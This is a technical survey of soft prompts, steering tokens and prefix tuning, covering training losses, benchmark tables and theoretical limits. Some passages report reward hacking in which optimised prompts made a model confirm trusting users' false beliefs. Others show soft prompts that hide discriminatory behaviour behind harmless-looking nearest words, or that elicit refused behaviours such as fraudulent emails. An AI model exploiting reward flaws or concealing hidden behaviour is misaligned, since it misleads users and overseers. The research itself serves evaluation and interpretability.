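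The zeros are less impressive than they look, because the same service guided the optimisation and graded the result. The program changed each request until the service gave the answer a low rating, so the figures show success on the training objective. When Qualcomm tested with a second guard, the apparent gain was considerably smaller, and a similar test would be useful here.

Harm ratings did not rise in a test on 210 harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks. This doesn't show that the answers stayed useful, since a refusal would also get a low rating. Most harmless requests are protected because the program doesn't change answers rated below 0.1. To check whether the other answers stayed useful, one would have to count refusals or compare the answers before and after.

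In the same experiments, steering again made a model less safe in one case. AdaSteer, which adjusts the strength of its steering vectors to each request, reduced Llama's flagged answers to disguised requests from 218 to 85, but raised its flagged answers to the direct requests in HarmBench from 17 to 22. Optimising the embeddings reduced both counts to zero, as rated by the same service, but took 11 to 12 seconds on average for each request it had to change, even on two workstation graphics cards. A trained soft prompt needs no such search when someone uses the model, which is a considerable advantage on a phone.

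## Tokens for a single behaviour, compared with instructions, and whether they can be read

The soft prompt that copied a guard model had 100 virtual tokens, but a simpler behaviour, such as answering in French, may need only one. In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) trained single virtual tokens to replace short written instructions, then combined them so that a model would follow several instructions at once. These "steering tokens" are different from steering vectors.

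Each trained token replaces a known instruction, so researchers can compare the two directly. They can also test whether the token is readable, because the instruction is the correct description of what it does.

### Turning an instruction into one vector

Training runs the same frozen model twice on the same question x. The first run, called the teacher, includes a written instruction I, such as "Answer in French." The second, called the student, has a virtual token v in place of the instruction. Both runs process the same answer y, and the program compares the probabilities they give to every possible next token. The loss is the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

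L(v) = KL( p(y | x, I) ‖ p(y | x, v) )

Training changes only v. If the loss reached zero, the virtual token would have exactly the same effect as the instruction on these answers.

Before comparing the two runs, the program divides the model's raw scores by 10, which evens out the probabilities. With only two possible words, probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001 would become 0.67 and 0.33. The virtual token therefore has to reproduce the instruction's effect on unlikely words as well as on the most likely one.

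Each token starts as the average embedding of the words in its instruction. Training uses 50,000 questions per behaviour and picks one of ten paraphrases of the instruction each time, so that the token doesn't depend on a particular wording. A larger model with 30 billion weights wrote the answers.

Radevski and colleagues trained tokens for 15 behaviours, which concern the answer's language, length in words, capitalisation and number of sentences. Software can check all of these, so the results don't depend on a judge model. But they provide little evidence about behaviours such as tone or bias, which are harder to check with software.

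The table shows the percentage of answers that followed a single instruction, averaged over the 15 behaviours.

| Model | Written instruction | Virtual token | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 3 billion weights | 92.0 | 93.4 | 95.5 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 90.4 | 91.1 | 94.1 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 93.2 | 92.7 | 93.8 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion weights | 91.7 | 92.0 | 91.5 |

The virtual token worked about as well as the instruction on all four models, which is what the loss trains it to do. There is therefore little reason to train a token for a single short instruction, because writing "Answer in French." takes no effort and uses only a few input tokens. A token would save more space if it replaced a long instruction.

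### How the method relates to prompt tuning

Radevski and colleagues accept "postfix tuning" as a description of their method because the virtual token comes after the user's question, but they distinguish the method from soft prompt tuning in two ways.

They argue that soft prompts used for fine-tuning typically add trained values to every layer, while steering tokens affect only the input. Prefix tuning does add values to every layer, but prompt tuning also affects only the input. Apart from its position, a steering token is a soft prompt with one virtual token.

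They consider the difference in goals more important. An ordinary soft prompt has to work for one task, whereas steering tokens have to work in combinations that never occurred in training. With 15 behaviours, there are far too many combinations to train a soft prompt for each.

### Combining several tokens

To combine behaviours, Radevski and colleagues train one more vector, the composition token c, which works like the word "and" between two instructions. The model receives the question followed by v₁, c and v₂, while the teacher receives the question with both written instructions. The behaviour tokens stay fixed, so training can't adjust them to improve one particular pair and has to find a value of c that helps with many pairs.

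A second loss term keeps c from becoming a copy of one of the behaviour tokens:

L = L_KL + λ Σ cos²(c, v_b)

The sum runs over the behaviour tokens used at this stage, and λ is normally 0.5. The squared cosine is 0 when two vectors are at right angles and 1 when they point in the same or opposite directions.

The composition token was trained on pairs drawn from 11 of the behaviours. The other four (German, title case, 70 to 90 words, and three sentences) had their own tokens but were left out of this training. The table shows the percentage of answers from the Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights that satisfied every instruction in a combination. "New" combinations include at least one of those four behaviours. Combinations of three are a further test, because training used only pairs.

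| Method | Two behaviours | Two, new | Three behaviours | Three, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 90.7 | 71.8 | 83.7 | 54.0 |
| Merged LoRA matrices | 81.5 | 44.8 | 58.4 | 17.6 |
| Behaviour tokens side by side | 81.3 | 62.1 | 59.6 | 33.2 |
| Tokens joined by the embedding of "and" | 82.9 | 66.4 | 68.8 | 47.1 |
| Tokens joined by the composition token | 90.9 | 76.9 | 83.1 | 59.5 |
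| Composition token and written instructions | 92.2 | 76.3 | 87.9 | 62.9 |

Without the trained composition token, the behaviour tokens did much worse than written instructions. Replacing it with the embedding of the word "and" recovered only part of the difference. Steering vectors failed almost completely, scoring 1.6% on familiar pairs, and produced broken text.

All methods did worse on new combinations, even written instructions, which needed no training, so some of the new combinations must be harder. German in title case is an example, because German already capitalises all nouns. The evidence of generalisation is the composition token's lead over written instructions, which was about five points.

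On new combinations of three behaviours, the tokens beat written instructions by 3 to 7 points on three Qwen models and on SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights. They did about as well as instructions on two Llama models and slightly worse on OLMo and Gemma.

Variation between training runs may also account for some of the lead. Radevski and colleagues tried four values of λ on the 4-billion-weight Qwen model. On new combinations of three, the tokens scored 59.8% at 0, 53.4% at 0.25, 60.7% at 0.5 and 51.3% at 1. They beat written instructions, which scored 55.6%, at only two of the four values. If the method isn't very sensitive to λ, as the researchers conclude, the swings between these scores are probably due to chance, and a five-point lead is no larger than those swings. Training several composition tokens with different seeds would settle this.

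The gain from using tokens and written instructions together is more convincing. On new combinations of both two and three behaviours, using them together beat written instructions alone on all eight models tested. For three behaviours, the gain ranged from 2.4 to 12.7 points. Some of the gain may come from giving the model each instruction twice. A comparison with a prompt that repeats the written instructions would show how much the trained tokens add.

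The starting value of the composition token had no visible effect on familiar pairs, where every starting value gave between 93% and 95% on the smaller Qwen model. On new pairs, starting from the embedding of "and" gave only 55.2% without the second loss term and 70.8% with it, while starting from zeros gave 66.9% without it and 69.1% with it. Testing only familiar pairs would have hidden the effects of both the starting value and the second loss term.

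### Where combinations fail

Radevski and colleagues then added a fourth behaviour, writing the answer in JSON, a structured data format. They used the Qwen model with 14 billion weights and the composition token they had trained on pairs. With the tokens alone, 53.5% of answers satisfied all four instructions, compared with 64.4% for written instructions and 67.5% for both. With three behaviours, the tokens had done better than written instructions, at 76.3% compared with 70.6%.

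The order of the tokens mattered much more than the order of written instructions. For the same four behaviours, the gap in success between the best and worst order averaged 60 percentage points with tokens and 19.5 points with written instructions. The researchers describe the decline in accuracy as contained, but a user who doesn't know the best order can't rely on the tokens to work.

The study also did little to check for side effects. A judge model rated answer quality from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.9 with the composition token, the same as with written instructions. But it rated only answers that had followed all the instructions, and the same model had written the training answers. Tests of mathematics or factual knowledge with the tokens attached would have been more informative.

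### How one added token resembles steering

Zhu and Zhu (2026) show in *One Token Can Be Enough* that a virtual token and a steering vector can have exactly the same effect on one part of the model, even though the token adds a position to the input and the vector changes an existing position.

Their proof concerns a single attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer. Each token has a weight a, which depends on how well the token matches what the current position is looking for, and a value v, the information it contributes. The head's output is the weighted average

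o = Σ aⱼvⱼ / Σ aⱼ

Real values are vectors, but this example uses single numbers for simplicity. Suppose the last token of a question has weight 2 and value 3, and all the earlier tokens together have weight 3 and value 0. Adding a prompt token with weight 1 and value 6 gives an output of (0 + 6 + 6) / 6 = 2. Changing the last token's weight to 3 and its value to 4 gives the same output without the prompt token, since (0 + 12) / 6 is also 2.

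A steering vector can make this change if the token's weight can be adjusted without affecting its value. Zhu and Zhu state the exact condition. The proof uses only the added token's internal vector, so it should hold for a virtual token as well as a word.

The match is limited to one head in one layer, with everything else held fixed. The attention weights also depend on the query, a vector computed at each position, so a steering vector that matches exactly at one position may not do so at another. Zhu and Zhu prove that the error grows at most in proportion to the distance from the new position's query to the nearest query for which the match is exact. On 100 examples with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, matching several prompt tokens was generally less accurate than matching one. The proof therefore doesn't show that a whole soft prompt is equivalent to a steering vector.

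The similarity led them to test whether steering could act briefly at the start, as a prompt does. Steering normally changes the activations at every generated token, but they changed them only at the last token of the prompt, or at five positions starting with that token. They tested this on four models with 1.7 to 32 billion weights. The five tasks were refusing harmful requests, writing positively, writing politely, and giving the final answer to a mathematics problem in each of two formats. For the first three, they calculated each steering vector from 100 positive and 100 negative examples.

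Changing a single token often kept much of the effect of continuous steering and reduced the models' accuracy on knowledge or mathematics questions less. It even affected the format of a final answer after a long calculation. Written prompts did well on sentiment, politeness and one of the formats, while steering was stronger on refusals and on the other format, which went against how the models usually answered.

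In an example from Zhu and Zhu, steering the last prompt token makes the model begin with "Sorry" and then refuse. The refusal could continue because the model has already written "Sorry", or because the change persists in the model's activations. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

The researchers also chose the layer and strength that changed the behaviour most while keeping at least 80% of the model's original score on the capability test, which allows considerable damage. When testing safety, they didn't count refusals of harmless requests, the side effect that was easy to miss with the guard-copying soft prompts. They didn't train any virtual tokens, so their results support short interventions in general but don't show how well a one-token soft prompt would work.

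### Nearest words that have nothing to do with the task

The simplest way to read a soft prompt is to look up the words nearest to it, but those words may only reflect its starting values, as in the object-detection experiments. Radevski and colleagues found that the French token was closest to the word "French" and the length tokens were closest to numbers such as "50" and "70". However, these tokens had started as averages of the words in their instructions. The composition token, which started from zeros, was not close to any word.

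Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed how unreliable this way of reading can be. They trained soft prompts that performed a task well while their nearest words spelled out an unrelated text of the researchers' choice. Their loss has two terms:

L = L_task + γ ‖P − E‖² / T

P is the soft prompt, E contains the embeddings of the chosen text, and T is the number of virtual tokens. The first term trains the soft prompt for the task, and the second keeps it close to the text. With γ set to 0.01, the second term preserved most of the words without reducing task performance much.

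The researchers used a GPT-2 model with 774 million weights, five text-classification datasets and 62 texts, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences. They started each soft prompt from the embeddings of its text and compared it with a soft prompt of the same length trained without the second term.

Average accuracy on film reviews fell only from 92.4% to 91.9%, and the soft prompts' nearest words had a 98% overlap with the chosen text. Accuracy fell most on a dataset of questions, from 88.0% to 86.0%, with an overlap of 86%. One soft prompt classified 89.2% of news articles correctly, although its nearest words were an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another classified reviews, although its nearest words formed a line of code.

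Compared with soft prompts not tied to any text, accuracy fell by about 1.5% on average, whether the text correctly described the task or was irrelevant. The nearest words therefore contained no useful information about what the soft prompts did.

This is possible because a virtual token can be anywhere in the region of embedding space where a given word is the nearest one. Small movements within that region can have large effects after many layers. The effect was stronger in larger models. The loss of accuracy on film reviews shrank from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.2% in the largest, which has 1.5 billion weights.

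Very short prompts were an exception. With four virtual tokens, it was hard to combine good accuracy with a close match to the chosen text, and the overlap with that text stayed below 60%. With 14 or more tokens, accuracy and overlap were both nearly as good as they could be.

Khashabi and colleagues had to train for this mismatch. Their results show that the nearest words can't prove what a soft prompt does, but not that ordinary soft prompts usually have misleading nearest words. They give the hypothetical example of a company that sells a soft prompt for ranking job applications. The company could publish the prompt's nearest words as a harmless description of the task while the prompt discriminated against a minority. Customers who tested it on a few applications might not notice the discrimination.

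Bailey et al. (2023), in *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature*, found that soft prompts occupy parts of the embedding space separate from those that contain natural language. The word nearest to a soft prompt token may therefore be far from it, which is another reason to distrust nearest words as a guide to the token's meaning.

### Asking the model what its soft prompt means

The Carnegie Mellon and Apple experiments had mixed results when they asked the model to describe its soft prompt. Maher also tried this in *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable*, a web report from April 2026. Maher trained soft prompts of four virtual tokens on Gemma 3, with 4 billion weights, to copy the effect of a written instruction, using the same kind of loss as Radevski and colleagues.

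The soft prompt for "Be concise." reproduced the instruction's effect almost perfectly, removing 97% of the KL divergence between the model without the instruction and the model with it. The soft prompt's nearest words were "London" and three words in Bengali, Chinese and Korean, none of them particularly close.

The model's own descriptions were little better. The best one mentioned summarising the initial instruction "in a concise way", but others were "Rewrite." and a request to continue the text. With a soft prompt for answering in Spanish, every description was in Spanish, and none of those shown clearly stated the instruction. Asking the model about a soft prompt requires attaching it, so the soft prompt changes that answer too.

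The same problem would be more serious with a soft prompt that makes a model give wrong answers, because the prompt could also make the model describe it wrongly. Maher's shorter report, *Interpretable soft prompt tuning via self-verbalization* (2026), states that models can't describe ordinary soft prompts. It lists wrong answers among the behaviours tested but gives no separate results for them.

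Maher then trained the soft prompt inside a short sentence, such as "Be ___.", "Please ___." or "You should ___.", instead of placing it before the user's message. The program varied the sentence from step to step. Because the sentence already expresses a command, the virtual tokens only need to supply its content.

This change made the soft prompts much easier for the model to describe. Its descriptions of the conciseness prompt included the exact instruction, "Be concise." Its descriptions of the Spanish prompt were now in English and included "Please respond in Spanish." The new conciseness prompt also copied the instruction slightly better, removing 99% of the divergence instead of 97%. According to the shorter report, the change also worked for wrong answers.

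To find out why, Maher used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activations into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. The written instruction to be concise activated 532 features in a middle layer. The ordinary soft prompt activated only 5 of them, while the one trained inside a sentence activated 36, including features for brevity and summaries. The Spanish instruction activated 210 features, of which the ordinary soft prompt activated 10 and the one trained inside a sentence activated 27.

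The new soft prompts activate some of the same important concepts as the instructions, but even the better soft prompts shared only 7% and 13% of the instructions' features. Maher's conclusion that the two activate the same concepts is therefore too broad.

In a harder test, Maher used a steering vector to push the model towards a dramatic literary style, a behaviour without an obvious description, and trained soft prompts to copy the result. Training inside a sentence now copied the behaviour less well, removing 66% of the divergence instead of 76%. The model described this soft prompt with phrases such as "Emulate J.G. Ballard.", but also named a character who doesn't seem to exist. Such descriptions give an idea of the style, but there is no correct answer to check them against.

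Both reports are web pages by one researcher, and the detailed results come from one small model and three behaviours. Maher judged the descriptions by reading them. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a web article about training new words, describes a stricter test, which uses the model's description of a new word as a written prompt in place of the word and checks whether the behaviour is the same. Maher suggests that models can describe these new words because training places them inside sentences.

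### Side effects that reading doesn't reveal

People can often spot a problem in a written instruction before using it. An instruction to answer "unknown" whenever a question mentions religion would look suspicious to anyone who read it. A soft prompt could have the same effect without any visible sign. Reading the virtual tokens would not have revealed that BERT's soft prompt against religious bias had made its stereotypes worse, or that KL training had made a model refuse most harmless questions. Researchers found these effects only by measuring them.

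A description of the intended behaviour wouldn't solve this problem. If a soft prompt makes answers concise but also less accurate, "Be concise." is a correct but incomplete description. Maher's reports tested whether the model could name the behaviour that training was meant to produce, not whether it would mention something unexpected. A side effect may also come from how the frozen model responds to the soft prompt, so even a perfect translation of the prompt into words might not mention it.

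Optimised text prompts are often more revealing. In 2026, Biddulph and Carroll studied reward hacking, in which training teaches a model to exploit a flaw in its scoring. They gave tasks with deliberate flaws to GEPA, a method in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a text prompt to raise the score. One task rewarded the model for agreeing with the false beliefs of trusting users but not of sceptical users.

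The resulting prompts described the exploits in plain language, so anyone who read them could see the problem. One prompt told the model to look at how the user had reacted to earlier advice and then either correct or confirm a false belief. The researchers could also delete the unwanted instructions and keep the useful ones, which reduced the exploitation. They couldn't edit a soft prompt this way, because its numbers don't separate into instructions.

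Even with a readable prompt, deleting the main description of an exploit sometimes left other phrases that indirectly encouraged it. A prompt may also omit an exploit that the model uses without being told to. In two of the three tasks, models given the written prompts scored lower than models whose weights had been trained. Biddulph and Carroll compared the written prompts with those trained models, not with soft prompts, so the contrast with soft prompts is indirect.

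Even a prompt made of real words can be unreadable. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) showed that an ordinary prompt can often be replaced with text that makes no sense to people but affects the model similarly. GEPA's prompts are readable largely because a language model writes them as ordinary instructions, whereas a search that picks tokens only for their effect on the score doesn't favour readable text.

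## Behaviour a soft prompt cannot reach, and what a failed attempt shows

A soft prompt may fail to produce a behaviour because training didn't find good values for its virtual tokens, or because no good values exist. These cases are hard to tell apart with a language model, since nobody knows how well the best possible soft prompt would do. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore chose coin-flip prediction, a task for which they could calculate the best possible result.

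### Coins of every bias and a mixture of two

The researchers trained two kinds of small network to predict the next flip in sequences of 100. One was a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with a single attention layer. The other was an LSTM, an older type that reads its input one step at a time. Each sequence came from a new coin, whose probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal chance. The networks had to estimate this probability from the flips so far. The best forecast of heads after k heads in n flips is

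(k + 1) / (n + 2)

A well-trained network therefore starts at 1/2 and reaches 11/12, or about 0.92, after ten heads in a row.

Genewein and colleagues then froze the networks and trained soft prompts for two new targets. In the first, every sequence comes from a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time. In the second, each sequence comes from one of two equally likely coins, which land heads 20% and 80% of the time. After ten heads in a row, the coin is almost certainly the 80% one, so the right forecast is about 0.80. The pretrained forecast of 0.92 is too high because it allows for coins that land heads 90% or 95% of the time, which don't occur in the mixture.

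A text prompt for such a network would be a short sequence of heads and tails before the real flips. The network treats these as extra observations of the same coin. A prefix of two heads and two tails almost corrects the forecast after ten heads, because (12 + 1) / (14 + 2) is 0.81. However, it makes other forecasts worse:

| Flips so far | Right forecast for the mixture | Pretrained network | With two heads and two tails in front |
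|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One head | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Two heads | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Ten heads | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Twenty heads | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The right forecast moves quickly at first and then stays at 0.80. Extra observations can slow the network's learning, but they can't make it learn quickly and then stop.

A lopsided prefix doesn't help either. After a prefix of 80 heads and 20 tails, the network predicts heads with a probability of about 0.79, which is close to correct for the 80% coin. But if the first ten real flips are all tails, it still predicts 0.72, when the correct probability is 0.20.

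In general, no sequence of flips can produce the mixture. Before any flips, the network gives every possible bias of the coin equal probability. After h heads and t tails, the probability it gives to a bias θ is proportional to θʰ(1 − θ)ᵗ, which has at most one peak. The mixture has two peaks, at 0.2 and 0.8, with no probability in between. Two heads and two tails, for example, put the peak at 0.5, a bias that neither coin has.

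This limit depends on the pretraining data. If the network had seen only coins that land heads less than a third or more than two thirds of the time, a balanced prefix would leave both groups possible. Genewein and colleagues also prove that a prompt can make an idealised predictor, one that considers every computable explanation of its data, approximate any computable target. But the prompt may have to be very long, and they don't know whether an efficient one exists.

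### Soft prompts compared with weight training

The argument about extra observations applies only to real heads and tails. A virtual token can take values that correspond to neither, so it can put the network into an internal state that no sequence of flips would produce. Experiments are needed to determine whether this overcomes the limit.

For the single coin, six virtual tokens were enough for both networks to predict as well as possible, which none of the 64 sequences of six real flips could achieve. One head and five tails, for instance, bring the first forecast only to 0.25, and six tails bring it to 0.125. The soft prompts, trained on sequences of 50 flips, also worked well on sequences of 200.

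For the mixture, soft prompts improved the forecasts but did not reach the optimum on either network. Training all the weights reached it, as did LoRA on the transformer, and both kept working on sequences longer than those used in training. On the LSTM, training the layer that converts flips into vectors, alone or with the output layer, could also be enough in some variants. The paper shows the remaining gaps in graphs but doesn't give their sizes.

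A poor training run is an unlikely explanation for the failure. The researchers trained every method on the same kind of data for 1,000 steps and repeated each run ten times with different seeds and starting values. The same procedure had worked on the single coin. Lengthening the soft prompt to 25 virtual tokens helped only marginally. The experiment doesn't prove that no soft prompt could work, but it is much stronger evidence of that than a single failed run.

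The networks are also tiny, and a large language model has learned from far more varied data than coin flips. Genewein and colleagues expect prompting to fail on tasks that require behaviour unlike anything in pretraining, though they acknowledge that it is hard to say which tasks those are for today's largest models. Predicting flips of a coin with a bias that never came up in training wouldn't be such a task, because the network has seen many similar coins.

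Soft prompts trained on untrained transformers, whose weights were random, came close to the optimum on the mixture, although their performance declined rapidly after 50 flips. On an untrained LSTM, soft prompts had very little effect. A soft prompt can therefore sometimes create a behaviour that the frozen network had never learned, which matters when people use soft prompts to find out what a model has already learned.

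### The soft prompt's share of attention

A second argument about limits starts from attention. With a soft prompt attached, the weighted average that a head computes, described in the previous section, splits into two parts:

output = (1 − α) · o + α · u

Here o is the output the head would give for the input alone, and u is the weighted average of the virtual tokens' values. The soft prompt's share of the total weight is

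α = weight of virtual tokens / (weight of virtual tokens + weight of input tokens)

Suppose the virtual tokens have a total weight of 2 and the input tokens have a total weight of 8. The soft prompt's share of the attention, α, is then 2/10, or 0.2. If a longer input has a total weight of 98, α falls to 2/100, or 0.02. To bring α back to 0.2, the virtual tokens would need a total weight of 24.5. But on the short input, those same tokens would take up about 75% of the attention, leaving only about 25% for the input.

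The formula also shows that a soft prompt doesn't change the ratio of attention between the input's words. Suppose the short input's weight of 8 consists of 6 for one word and 2 for another. Without the soft prompt, these words receive 75% and 25% of the attention. With it, they receive 60% and 20%, and the virtual tokens receive the other 20%. The first word still gets three times as much attention as the second, whatever values the virtual tokens have. LoRA can change the matrices that produce these weights, so it could make the second word more important than the first.

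Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) argued in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* that a prefix can't change the relative attention among the input tokens and can only push a layer's output in a fixed direction. These limits also apply to soft prompts, because a prefix can have the same effect as a soft prompt if it is set in each layer to the values the soft prompt would produce there. According to Petrov and colleagues, prefixes can bring out or combine skills from pretraining but can't teach a completely new task. Training the same number of weights inside the model can be enough to learn such a task, so the small number of trained values doesn't fully explain the failure.

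Petrov and colleagues later weakened the claim. In the first version of their paper, from October 2023, they called prefix tuning "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning and said it can't learn tasks that need new attention patterns. In the revised version of April 2024, they changed this to "potentially less expressive" and said that these methods "may not be able to" learn such tasks.

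A prefix is also restricted in where it acts. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) points out that prefix tuning changes only the output of attention heads, while adapters can also change the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. The paper found that where the changes were made had a large effect on performance. Within a head, however, a prefix with at least as many vectors as the head has dimensions isn't restricted to changing the output in a few directions.

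### What one virtual token can do in theory

Soft prompts can still do much more than text prompts of the same length. If a text prompt is one token from a vocabulary of V tokens, and the model always continues with the most probable token, the prompt can produce at most V different continuations. This limit doesn't apply to a virtual token, which can take infinitely many values.

Petrov and colleagues compared real and virtual tokens as prompts for LLaMA-7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Trying every real token as the prompt gave 24,426 different continuations. Varying a single virtual token gave 46,812 different continuations of ten tokens each, without an exhaustive search. The model therefore responds to values between and beyond those of real tokens, but these counts don't show whether the additional continuations are useful.

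They also constructed a transformer in which one virtual token can determine the answer to every one-token question. With ten possible tokens, there are ten billion ways to assign one-token answers to the ten questions, and a one-token text prompt could select at most ten of these assignments. The virtual token contains the list of answers, and the network's weights look up the right one.

In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) proved a broader result of this kind. They showed that a transformer exists that can approximate any function from a large class, as closely as desired, when given a suitable soft prompt. The class covers functions that turn one sequence of vectors into another, provided that small changes to the input never cause disproportionately large changes to the output. The proof divides the possible inputs and outputs into a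 fine grid, which leaves a finite number of functions. It builds all of them into the transformer, and the soft prompt selects one.

*Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) later took up the same question and answered it positively in its title. Such results don't contradict the limits described above. A soft prompt can produce almost anything if someone designs the model's weights for that purpose, but an ordinary language model's weights come from its training.

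### Two examples that no soft prompt can fit

Wang, Chauhan and colleagues proved that there can be two training examples that no soft prompt, whatever its length, can make a one-layer transformer fit together. Both examples end with the same token but require different outputs at that position.

This follows from the attention formula, in which the virtual tokens' contribution, u, depends only on their own values and on the token at the current position. Both examples end with the same token, so they receive the same u. Adding virtual tokens widens the choice of u, but both examples still receive the same one.

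A simplified example, which uses vectors of two numbers and ignores the steps after attention, shows how this can make the task impossible. Suppose that without a soft prompt, the head outputs (0, 0) for the first example and (0, 1) for the second, and the target outputs are (1, 0) and (0, 2). The formula gives a point on the line between the original output and u. To reach (1, 0) from (0, 0), u must lie on the horizontal axis to the right of (1, 0). To reach (0, 2) from (0, 1), u must lie on the vertical axis above (0, 2). No point meets both conditions, so no single u works for both examples.

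Training the feed-forward layer's weights avoids the problem. As long as the two examples produce different vectors after attention, the layer can learn to map each one to its own target.

The researchers confirmed this by constructing three such pairs of examples for a small transformer with vectors of ten numbers and training with each method five times. With prompt tuning, the error stopped falling once the soft prompt reached a certain length. Training the feed-forward weights reduced the error almost to zero, and training a small LoRA matrix reduced it to below one ten-billionth.

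Another theorem shows that, for some sets of n examples, a one-layer transformer needs at least n virtual tokens to fit them all. If each token is a vector of width d, that means training at least n × d numbers. The number of parameters LoRA needs also grows in proportion to n × d, so the theorem doesn't prove that LoRA needs fewer. However, the researchers point out that a soft prompt may need more than this minimum.

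These theorems require exact output vectors, but a language model generates each word from a list of probabilities, so a roughly correct vector often produces the right word. The two-example theorem also applies only to one layer, and the researchers call extending it to several layers an important next step.

The researchers do have a result for deeper networks, but it depends on strong conditions. If no layer can enlarge small differences between inputs, no soft prompt can make two different inputs produce exactly the same output. The condition on the attention layers becomes harder to guarantee as the virtual tokens grow larger. When the researchers trained a soft prompt for LLaMA 7B to judge whether one text follows from another, its vectors kept growing until the loss levelled off. They attribute this growth to the soft prompt's limited capacity. The growth is consistent with the theory,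 but it could have other causes.

### The reply from 2025

In *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) accept that prefix tuning performs poorly on modern language models but reject the usual explanation. They argue that a prefix does change the attention pattern in a deep model.

In the first layer of a two-layer model, the two words in the earlier example keep their three-to-one ratio of attention weights. But the soft prompt changes the layer's outputs at the two words' positions by different amounts, because α and u vary with position. The second layer computes its attention weights from these outputs, so its ratio could become one to one or even reverse.

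In one of two kinds of measurement supporting their argument, Wang, Chen and colleagues compared the last layer's attention in Llama 2 7B and Qwen 2.5 3B with and without a trained prefix. They left out the prefix positions and rescaled the rest to compare only the relative attention among real tokens. The pattern changed visibly with the prefix. This directly tests the disputed point, but they show only one example from each of two datasets.

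For the second measurement, they compared representations in a middle layer of the Qwen model using a similarity score that is 1 for identical representations. The score was 0.998 after LoRA, but 0.880 with a prefix of 16 vectors, 0.824 with 32 and 0.796 with 64. Prefix tuning thus changed the model's internal processing more than LoRA did. This is weaker evidence about attention, because adding u to a head's output changes the representations even if the ratios stay the same. An untrained prefix would probably lower the score too, but the comparison doesn't include one.

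The researchers instead blame the trade-off in α. A long prefix takes attention away from the input, while a short prefix has little effect on a long input. Their own method, PrefixMemory-Tuning, takes the trained part out of the average. The head's output becomes

o + φ(q)M

where q is the vector that describes what the current position is looking for, φ is a fixed function and M is a trained matrix. The output for the input, o, keeps its full weight however strong the trained part is.

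They tested the methods on three classification tasks, with one training example per class. Each figure is the percentage of correct answers, averaged over five runs.

| Model and task | Prefix tuning | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | PrefixMemory-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, emotions | 5.6 | 36.2 | 32.7 | 45.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, encyclopaedia topics | 61.3 | 90.1 | 92.6 | 92.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, dates | 21.3 | 67.4 | 38.8 | 71.2 |
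| Qwen 2.5 3B, emotions | 21.2 | 26.8 | 37.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, encyclopaedia topics | 82.0 | 89.5 | 94.4 | 96.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, dates | 52.0 | 61.4 | 67.4 | 76.6 |

Prefix tuning was the worst method in every row. However, PrefixMemory-Tuning both removes the competition for attention and replaces the prefix with a more flexible matrix, so the improvement could come from either change. Testing a prefix outside the average but without the flexible matrix would show how much the trade-off matters.

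The prefix may also have trained badly. On the date task, which has six possible answers, Llama 2 scored only slightly better than guessing. The paper gives a single learning rate, 0.00002. If this rate also applied to prefix tuning, it may have been too low, since Janusko and colleagues used 0.03 for the virtual tokens of their judges. How the prefix is parameterized can matter too. In *Revisiting Prefix-tuning*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found that prefixes can learn from fewer examples if the vectors that attract attention and the vectors that supply content share a common structure. They consider this choice of parameters a key factor in whether prefix tuning matches full fine-tuning.

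### Where the two sides disagree

Both sides accept the attention formula, including the fixed ratio of attention between input tokens when everything entering the layer stays the same, and agree that prefix tuning works best when it can use skills from pretraining. They disagree about whether the limit in one layer explains failures in a model with dozens of layers. Petrov and colleagues attribute possible failures to tasks that need new attention patterns. Wang, Chen and colleagues argue that the patterns do change and that the real problem is competition between the prefix and the input.

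Neither side has shown which attention patterns a soft prompt can produce in a deep model. A change in the pattern doesn't mean training can produce the one a task needs. The two explanations suggest different remedies. If the soft prompt gets too small a share of attention, a longer one may help with long inputs, but if the task needs a pattern that the soft prompt can't produce, only changing the model itself will help.

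### Using the number of tokens as a measure of distance

Some researchers use soft prompts to find out what a model can do. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) uses the number of virtual tokens needed to produce a behaviour as a measure of how far it is from what the model already does. A behaviour that takes one token is close, while the model needs much more information to produce one that takes many.

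Suppose a developer wants to know how easily a model could be made to write convincing fraudulent emails. If a soft prompt with one virtual token is enough, a user might well find a text prompt with the same effect. If it takes 64 virtual tokens, the behaviour is harder to reach, at least from the input. This test has an advantage over asking the model directly, because training searches for the behaviour even if the model normally refuses.

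*Soft Prompts for Evaluation* warns that failing to find a soft prompt that works doesn't prove the model lacks the ability. The learning rate may have been wrong, there may have been too few examples, or a different method may still bring out the behaviour. In the coin experiment, LoRA reached a target that soft prompts had missed with the same frozen transformer.

The number of tokens needed also depends on how well the soft prompt is trained. A behaviour that seems to need 16 virtual tokens may need only four with better starting values. The number found in an experiment is therefore only an upper limit on the distance, and it applies only to the model, examples and required success rate used there. Comparing two behaviours requires putting similar effort into training a prompt for each.

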